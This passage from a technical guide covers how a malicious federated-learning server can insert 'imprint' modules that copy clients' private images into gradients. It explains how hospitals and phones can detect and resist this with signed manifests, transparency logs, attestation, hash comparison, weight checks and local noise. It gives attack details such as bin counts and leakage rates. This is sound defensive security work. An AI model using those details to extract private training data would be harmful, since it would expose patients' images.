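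A client's copy of the model is stronger evidence if the server signed the model and the round number when it sent them. Otherwise, the server's operator can claim that the client altered the file. Copies that only the server keeps are much weaker evidence, because the operator could store an honest model and send out another. A signed copy can establish exactly what the server sent, but too late to protect the data from that round.

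### Signed manifests in a public log

An auditor can use a public log, often called a transparency log, to see which architectures clients could accept, without any sampling. People can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove or change one unnoticed. The log's operator issues a signed confirmation, called an inclusion proof, for each new entry, and clients can refuse any architecture that comes without one.

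Eichner and colleagues use this method for Google's federated system. They sign the server programs that handle personal data and the rules for using that data, then publish the signatures in Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Outsiders who watch the log for new entries from Google's key can find all the programs and rules that any phone would accept. Without the log, they would have to read records from one phone at a time, and might need to examine every phone to be sure of finding all the versions.

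A federated learning project could publish its manifests in the same way. A server then couldn't show one hospital a special manifest without leaving a public record of it. If the project also logged the hash of each round's model, and allowed only one entry per round, clients could detect different versions by checking their models against the log, without messaging one another.

The log records manifests whether or not they contain an imprint module, so it helps only if somebody reads it. Clients must also trust the log's operator to protect the signing key, since anyone who has the key could issue a false inclusion proof.

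### Rebuilding the code and recomputing the model

An auditor who has read a program's source code still needs to check that clients run that program. If a build is reproducible, everyone who compiles the same source code with the same instructions gets an identical file. The auditor can then compare this file's hash with that of the installed program. If hospitals receive their training code from the server, this comparison would reveal whether the server altered it after the review.

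Proving what code runs is harder for phones than for servers. Eichner and colleagues publish the source code of the part that runs on the phone, but other companies build it into their own apps, which may be proprietary or not reproducible. Eichner and colleagues therefore claim to prove only what runs on the server.

Reproducible code also lets an auditor recalculate the server's results. In FedSGD, an auditor who has the current model, the step size and the average gradient can compute the model the server should send next. If the server inserted binning weights between two rounds, the model it sent wouldn't match this result. The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences between processors, but binning weights would normally cause far larger differences.

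Some designs also have the clients calculate the new model themselves from a sum they have verified. Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum is pointless if the server alone then decides on the new parameters. But recalculation can't detect a module that was already in the first model. If the model contains an imprint module, the sum contains private pictures, and publishing it for verification would reveal them to everyone. An auditor should therefore receive the sums in confidence and check the first model before anything else.

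### Attesting the server's code

Remote attestation lets outsiders check which program is running on a server they can't inspect directly. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes the basic procedure for a system that collects statistics from people's devices. The operator publishes the program for audit, along with its hash. When the program starts in a trusted execution environment, the hardware measures it and signs the result. The client's device compares this measurement with the published hash and sends its data only if they match. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), which applies federated learning to agriculture, the measurement covers the operating system's kernel and the boot settings as well as the program.

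A match proves that the server runs the published program. If that program only adds up the updates, the attestation doesn't cover the model sent to clients. The attestation also doesn't guarantee that the operator uses the program properly. *DIST-FL* (2026) found that a dishonest operator can still manipulate which clients take part and reset the protected program to an earlier state to make it repeat an aggregation.

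In Eichner and colleagues' more ambitious design, the phone encrypts its update and attaches a policy that lists every processing step the update may go through, and how often. A protected program called the ledger holds the decryption keys and gives them only to other protected programs that the policy names. The ledger keeps the keys in the same memory as the record of past uses, so an operator who tries to erase the record by restarting the ledger also loses the keys. With a single ledger, this stops the operator from processing the same update again. When several machines share the ledger's work, they need an additional protocol to agree on the record.

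The policy can also require differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result depends on any one person. The program caps each person's contribution and adds random noise to the total. The parameter $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it, apart from a tiny probability of failure.

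Limiting the size of each update and adding noise to the sum before the operator sees it can protect clients even if the server sends them an imprint module. Suppose the program scales each update down to a norm of at most 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the sum. A copied 32-by-32-pixel color image takes up 3,072 entries, so the norm limit keeps a typical entry of the image to at most 0.018, and the noise is about 55 times as strong as the image.

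Differential privacy is especially useful when a company wants to keep its model's architecture secret. Eichner and colleagues treat the secret model as untrusted code and show that the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model does to a person's data, provided it handles one person at a time and keeps nothing in memory between people. If it could process several people together, it could return many copies of one person's data. The program would count each copy as a different person's contribution, and the noise would be too weak.

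However, Pasquini and colleagues point out that in many deployed systems the server adds the noise, so a malicious server can leave it out. Clients can add noise themselves, but this usually reduces the model's accuracy much more. Alternatively, attestation can prove that the server's program adds the noise.

In 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice* listed verifying such guarantees among the main unsolved problems. Google has since made considerable progress, first using attested, open-source programs for statistics from Gboard, its phone keyboard. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, it then extended them to the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. By September 2026 it was also training models this way. In a live test reported in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, an English typing model trained three times as fast as the production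 model with a third of the privacy budget, and performed equally well on the main measures of usability.

### What attested hardware leaves open

All of this depends on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory use). Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. They therefore combine attestation with a new form of secure aggregation, so that an individual's unencrypted data never appears in the server's memory, even inside the protected part. Google plans to use this for statistics about Android's safety features, but it doesn't yet cover model training.

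The measurement is also less informative when the customer cannot inspect the software behind it. *SoK* (2025), a study of protected virtual machines in public clouds, found that Google Cloud supplies closed-source firmware, the software that starts the machine. A customer can compare its measurement only with a value from Google, so it still has to trust Google. Eichner and colleagues use different firmware that anyone can rebuild from source code and that is small enough for one expert to review. A hospital that rents a protected machine should find out which kind of firmware it has before relying on the attestation.

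Large models also need graphics processors, and Eichner and colleagues described protection for these as very limited. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points to one example, Nvidia's H100, on which the protected area spans both the main processor and the graphics processor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A server can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no special hardware, to show that it followed a procedure. The proof convinces others that the server did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The server can always produce a proof that passes if it did the calculation correctly, and has almost no chance of doing so otherwise.

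*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a server that is supposed to protect the model from malicious clients. The server compares each client's trained model with models from the previous round, removes those that differ too much, and proves to the clients that it did so correctly. The proof shows that the server handled the incoming updates as promised, but not that the model it sends out is harmless.

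A proof would have to show that the outgoing model follows from the previous model and the clients' updates. It would detect the same changes as an auditor's recalculation, without revealing the sum to anybody. However, Han and colleagues found that proving calculations on full models took so much computation that they use only the second-to-last layer. That shortcut would be of little use against an inserted module, which usually sits at the front of the model.

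### Why someone still has to review the architecture

Suppose a server operator proposes the ResNet-18 with the 128-bin module as the project's official architecture, and the hospitals sign the manifest without asking what the module is for. Every hospital receives the same model, so the hashes agree and the masks cancel. The manifest is in the public log, and anyone can rebuild the code. The hardware confirms that the server runs the published program, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that it averaged the updates correctly. The server can still read the patients' images from the sum because the approved model copies them.

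Attested differential privacy is the exception because it limits what the operator can learn from any model. Without it, the project depends on someone doing the layer-by-layer review described earlier. In Eichner and colleagues' system, a phone can require a second signature, from an independent auditor, before it accepts a server program or a policy. They described this as promising future work in March 2025, when Google's production system didn't yet use it. Phones could apply the same rule to an architecture manifest, which also needs a second signature.

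### Official guidance

Britain's privacy regulator has also warned against relying on federated learning alone. Its view appears in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), part of a blog series that the British government produced with NIST. The regulator calls technologies like this "not a silver bullet" and says that security and privacy risks can remain. Most of these technologies still involve processing personal information, and the organisation must ensure that it does so lawfully.

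In its guidance, the AEPD calls for security across the whole system, because attackers can otherwise break in at the weakest point. It also calls for a careful technical and legal analysis of the updates and their risks. This advice is general, but it applies directly to a project that attests its aggregation program and then trains whatever architecture the server supplies. A participating hospital should be able to show who reviewed the architecture, which version they approved and how the hospital checked that the models it trained were the approved ones.

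## Running the checks in order and acting on an alarm

A client has to finish its checks before it sends an update, because it can't take the update back. An alarm raised afterwards can show what the server did and help protect later rounds, but the server already has any images the update contained.

It makes sense to begin with the checks that are quick and give a definite answer:

| Check | What the client compares | Cost for a ResNet-18 | If it fails |
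|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The received layers and code with the signed manifest | Less than one training step | Stop |
| Versions | A hash of the whole model with other clients' hashes or a public log | One short message per client | Stop |
| Weights | Rows, biases and filters with the patterns of known attacks | 0.16 seconds for the linear layers | Stop, unless the agreed starting values explain it |
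| Behaviour | Losses and gradients with those of the last trusted model | 1.4 seconds and 10.5 seconds | Hold the update and run a second check |
| Update | The finished update with the client's own examples | About a second for D-SNR | Withhold the update |

The client should repeat all the checks in every round. On the data-centre hardware that Carletti and colleagues used, the weight and behaviour checks together take about 12 seconds a round, which would add up to 40 minutes over 200 rounds.

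All the checks except the last can run before training, which Wang and Li point out also saves the client from training a model it will reject. The last, the update check, needs a gradient. Besides measuring D-SNR, the client can try the attack on itself. For each linear layer that receives raw data, it sorts the units by bias, subtracts neighbouring rows of the gradient, divides as the server would, and looks for its own examples among the results. This applies Fowl and colleagues' formula from the client's side, and no detection rates exist for it. It works better than testing the update with a search-based attack. Fowl and colleagues found that ordinary search methods have trouble exploiting an imprint module, so a client that relied on them would miss the module.

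### A hospital that receives a 128-bin module

Suppose ten hospitals are training the ResNet-18 from the earlier example, each with batches of 64 images. In round 40, one of them receives the model with a 128-bin imprint module placed in front of it.

If the hospital builds the network from its own code and accepts only weights, loading fails. The hospital should treat the error as an alarm and leave strict mode on. If the server also supplies the code, the hospital compares the model with the manifest and finds the four extra tensors. It should stop there, because this is not the model the hospitals approved, whatever the later results.

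If the hospital continued and the server could see its update separately, a single gradient would expose about 39 of the 64 images. With secure aggregation, 640 images from ten hospitals would share the 128 bins, and the formula for independent examples gives only about four exposed images in total. The server could expose more images with a larger module, but the manifest would reveal that module just as easily.

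To find out the extent of the attack, the hospital can still run the other checks on a computer disconnected from the server. Under secure aggregation, all ten models must contain the extra layers, but perhaps only one has the binning weights. Comparing the models' hashes would show whether one differs from the rest. The weight check finds identical rows, so the server's operator can hardly explain the module as a harmless test layer.

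Without a manifest, the hospital depends mainly on the weight check. The loss test and D-SNR may both miss the module, but the hospital shouldn't dismiss the failed weight check for that reason, because each test detects a different kind of tampering. Running the attack on the hospital's own update would be more persuasive, since it would recover recognisable copies of the hospital's images.

### A module with two bins

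If the server instead sends the two-row module that copies a single image, the manifest comparison again detects the insertion, however small the module is.

Without a manifest, this module is much harder to catch. Its rank ratio is 0.5, which the standard threshold flags but the conservative one does not. A client that skips the diversity test on very small layers to avoid false alarms would also miss the identical rows. It should still compare the directions of the rows in any layer that receives raw data, however small. A layer that reduces 3,072 numbers to two is unusual enough in an image classifier to be worth questioning.

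By trying the attack on its update, a client learns only whether that update exposes an image to this module. The module isolates an image in about 37% of batches, and in those the client finds its own image. In the other 63%, the client finds nothing and the update is safe from this module, but the next update may not be.

### A phone app whose server defines the architecture

A phone that runs whatever graph the server sends usually has no manifest. If the app comes from an outside developer, the phone's platform operator could hold the approved manifest and reject any graph that doesn't match it. If the app's maker controls both the client and the server, the phone must start with the weight check. It can add the loss test if it has kept a model from an earlier round.

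The phone also has to respond to an alarm without asking its owner, who can't judge whether it's right. The obvious response is to skip the round, and training hardly suffers if a few phones out of thousands drop out. But a loss test probably flags people with unusual data more often than others, because the shared model fits their data badly. If their phones keep skipping rounds, the model will continue to fit that data badly.

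Reporting alarms to an independent organisation would help against some attacks. If a million phones each train three times a day with a false positive rate of 0.1%, they raise about 3,000 false alarms a day. An attack on every phone would cause a sudden jump in the daily total, but an attack on one phone would add too few alarms to notice.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a client takes part in 200 rounds, the server attacks in one of them, and the detector always catches the attack, as Carletti and colleagues' detector did. The other 199 rounds can produce only false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is then roughly one divided by one plus the expected number of false alarms. The table applies this to three false positive rates that Carletti and colleagues measured with ten clients:

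| Experiment | False positive rate | False alarms in 199 honest rounds | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA on CIFAR-10, standard thresholds | 33.9% | 67.5 | 1.5% |
| The same, conservative thresholds | 4.1% | 8.2 | 11% |
| Paired weights on MNIST, standard thresholds | 0.1% | 0.2 | 83% |

The highest false alarm rate comes from a ResNet-18 with ten clients on CIFAR-10, a setup much like the hospitals' project. A hospital that withheld its update after every such alarm would miss a third of its rounds. If all ten hospitals had this false alarm rate and their errors were independent, four or more would withhold their updates in about 46% of rounds. Secure aggregation that tolerates the loss of up to a third of its clients would fail in those rounds, even without an attack.

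A difference from the manifest is much stronger evidence than a statistical alarm, because ordinary training can't add a layer, while even an honest model can behave unusually after a difficult round. The difference may still have an innocent explanation, such as an unannounced upgrade or a change in how the software names layers, and the hospital can check by reading the list of differences. Until it has done so, it has no approved model to train, so it can stop immediately without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

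A second check should use different information, because repeating the loss test on the same images gives the same answer. The hospital could ask other hospitals for hashes of the model they received. In Carletti and colleagues' simulation with ten clients, the server sent the tampered model to two victims and the honest one to everyone else. A victim that compared hashes with one randomly chosen client would discover the difference eight times out of nine, and a victim that compared with two would always discover it. Nearly all of the 67 or so false alarms would disappear, because everyone receives the same file in honest rounds.

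The hospitals could compare hashes in every round, since this takes less work than the loss test. They would then need the statistical tests mainly for attacks in which the server sends every hospital the same tampered model. Because the hashes would match in such an attack, matching hashes don't show that the model is safe, and each hospital should still examine the model's weights and try the attack on its own update before sending anything.

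### Withholding the update and warning others

Wang and Li recommend that a client abstain from the round and withhold its update. This prevents any leak in that round, and the client misses only one round of training, so even a doubtful alarm can justify abstaining. Accusing the server's operator requires much better evidence. If the architecture doesn't match, the client should stay out until someone has explained the difference, because the server could send a clean model in the next round and try again later.

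Carletti and colleagues' detector also notifies the server. This could help if the cause is a mistake, but an attacker would learn which check to avoid next time. The hospital should first save the evidence and warn the other participants.

The hospital should keep the model file exactly as it arrived, together with the round number, the server's signature and the test results. If the module worked, any update the hospital has already computed from that model contains patients' images, so the hospital should delete the update or protect it like the original records. It shouldn't send the update to an auditor as if it were a harmless technical file.

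A warning to the other hospitals helps most if it reaches them before they send their updates, through a channel the server doesn't control. The hash and the list of extra tensors are enough for them to check their own copies, and neither contains patient data. If at least four of the ten then withdraw, secure aggregation with the limit described above can't finish, which also protects hospitals that missed the warning.

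### Removing the layers or adding noise to them

Nandi and colleagues designed DRArmor to let a client continue training after it detects malicious layers. The client can protect the suspicious layers in three ways:

- It can add random noise to their gradients, with more noise for layers it is more certain about.
- It can pixelate the gradients, which means dividing them into blocks and replacing each block with its average.
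- It can prune the layers, which means removing them and connecting the layers on either side, with an extra layer if the sizes don't match.

They compared DRArmor on CIFAR-100 with defences that treat the whole model:

| Defence | Images leaked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Soteria | 41.8% | 82.4% |
| Laplace noise | 26.4% | 80.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 82.1% |
| DRArmor | 12.2% | 86.7% |

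Soteria hides part of the gradient of the last linear layer. That may explain its weak result, since an inserted module usually leaks from the front of the network. DRArmor leaks the least and keeps more accuracy than the other defences, but it still leaks one image in eight to the server, while a client that withheld its update would leak none.

The accuracy figures need some caution. Another table in the paper lists the undefended CIFAR-100 model's accuracy as 89.4%, not 92.5%. The paper also describes this network as having ten outputs, although CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

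The cost of each response is clearer from the paper's comparison across datasets. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Noise and pixelation, module at start | Pruning, module at start | Noise and pixelation, module deeper | Pruning, module deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
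| Cats and dogs | 5.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet | 8.2 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 16.5 |

These losses are surprisingly large, since removing exactly the three inserted layers should restore the original network with very little loss. Nandi and colleagues attribute part of them to false alarms, which cause DRArmor to damage honest layers. But they put the effect of false alarms at no more than 4.8 points, and at 2.6 points for ImageNet with the module at the start, where the loss from pruning is 15.9 points. The replacement connections may account for some of the rest.

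Noise also protects less than the leakage rate suggests. Nandi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2 to the flagged layers, and people could still recognise objects in the reconstructed pictures. Pixelation left mosaics of coloured blocks with no recognisable objects. They report that pruning reduces leakage to zero, but this holds only if the client finds every leaking layer, and DRArmor often misses some.

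Pruning also changes the shape of the client's update, and Nandi and colleagues write that the server silently discards updates that don't have the shape it expects. The client's training then has no more effect than if it had withheld the update. The client could keep the expected shape by sending zeros for the inserted layers, and a hospital with a manifest could do this reliably because it knows exactly which layers to leave out. But it would still be training weights from a server it has just caught tampering, so it has little reason to continue.

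### Local differential privacy

A client can also protect its update without detecting anything. In local differential privacy, the client limits the size of its update and adds random noise before sending it. Yue and colleagues call this the strongest of the differential privacy variants they review, because each client protects itself. Fowl and colleagues similarly recommend it because it doesn't need the server's coordination or consent.

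But a small amount of noise doesn't stop an imprint module. Fowl and colleagues could still see private images after adding Laplace noise at a level of 0.01. Noise in a small bias gradient can enormously change the result of the server's division, but it changes every pixel by the same factor. If noise changes the bias gradient from 2 to 1, the recovered image is twice as bright but shows the same picture. The server can also make the module's gradients larger, so that fixed noise matters less, unless the client limits the size of its update before adding noise.

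Adding enough noise to hinder the attack also reduces the model's accuracy. In the comparison above, Gaussian noise on the whole model lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, and the attack still recovered about a fifth of the images. Gong and colleagues recovered images from a malicious server's model at a privacy budget of ε = 10, and found that stricter budgets significantly reduced training accuracy. Since an attack could come in any round, the client has to accept this loss of accuracy in every round.

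Recent results for honest servers show a similar trade-off. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with noise levels of 0.001 and 0.004. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 87.1% at the lower level and 85.1% at the higher. On chest X-rays it fell from 91.2% to about 85% at both levels, and several attacks still recovered recognisable anatomy.

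They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that the update still points partly in the right direction. This kept accuracy on the X-rays at 89.3–89.8% and turned the reconstructions mostly into noise. However, they tested only ordinary gradient inversion, in which information about an image is spread over the whole gradient. An inserted module concentrates it in a few thousand entries. If a client limits its update to a norm of 1, a typical entry of a copied 32-by-32-pixel image can be as large as 0.018, as in the earlier example. Even in a copy half as strong, a typical entry of about 0.009 is more than twice the noise level of 0.004 that lowered accuracy by six points.

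Ren and Zhang's own method would do worse in this example. At the milder of their two main settings, the noise has 4.9 times the norm of the gradient, but it is spread over all 12 million entries of the hospitals' tampered model. The noise in each entry is therefore only about 0.0014 times the gradient's norm, and the copied image is six times as strong. A client shouldn't assume that a defence against ordinary gradient inversion also works against an inserted module.

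Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per entry would hide the copy, but adding it locally makes the average noisier. If protected hardware adds the noise once to the sum of ten updates, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If each of the ten hospitals adds its own, the standard deviation is 1/√10, or about 0.32. With *n* clients, local noise is √*n* times as strong in the average as noise added once to the sum, so this gap widens as more clients join, even though the noise in the average shrinks.

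For ten hospitals, this much noise would probably make training useless, and a reviewed manifest protects them from inserted modules without reducing accuracy. Local noise makes more sense for a phone app with many thousands of users and no agreed architecture. It may also suit a network for patient records that begins with a large linear layer, which can leak data without tampering. In either case, the client's own software has to limit the update's size and add the noise, because a server that supplies the training code could leave out both steps.
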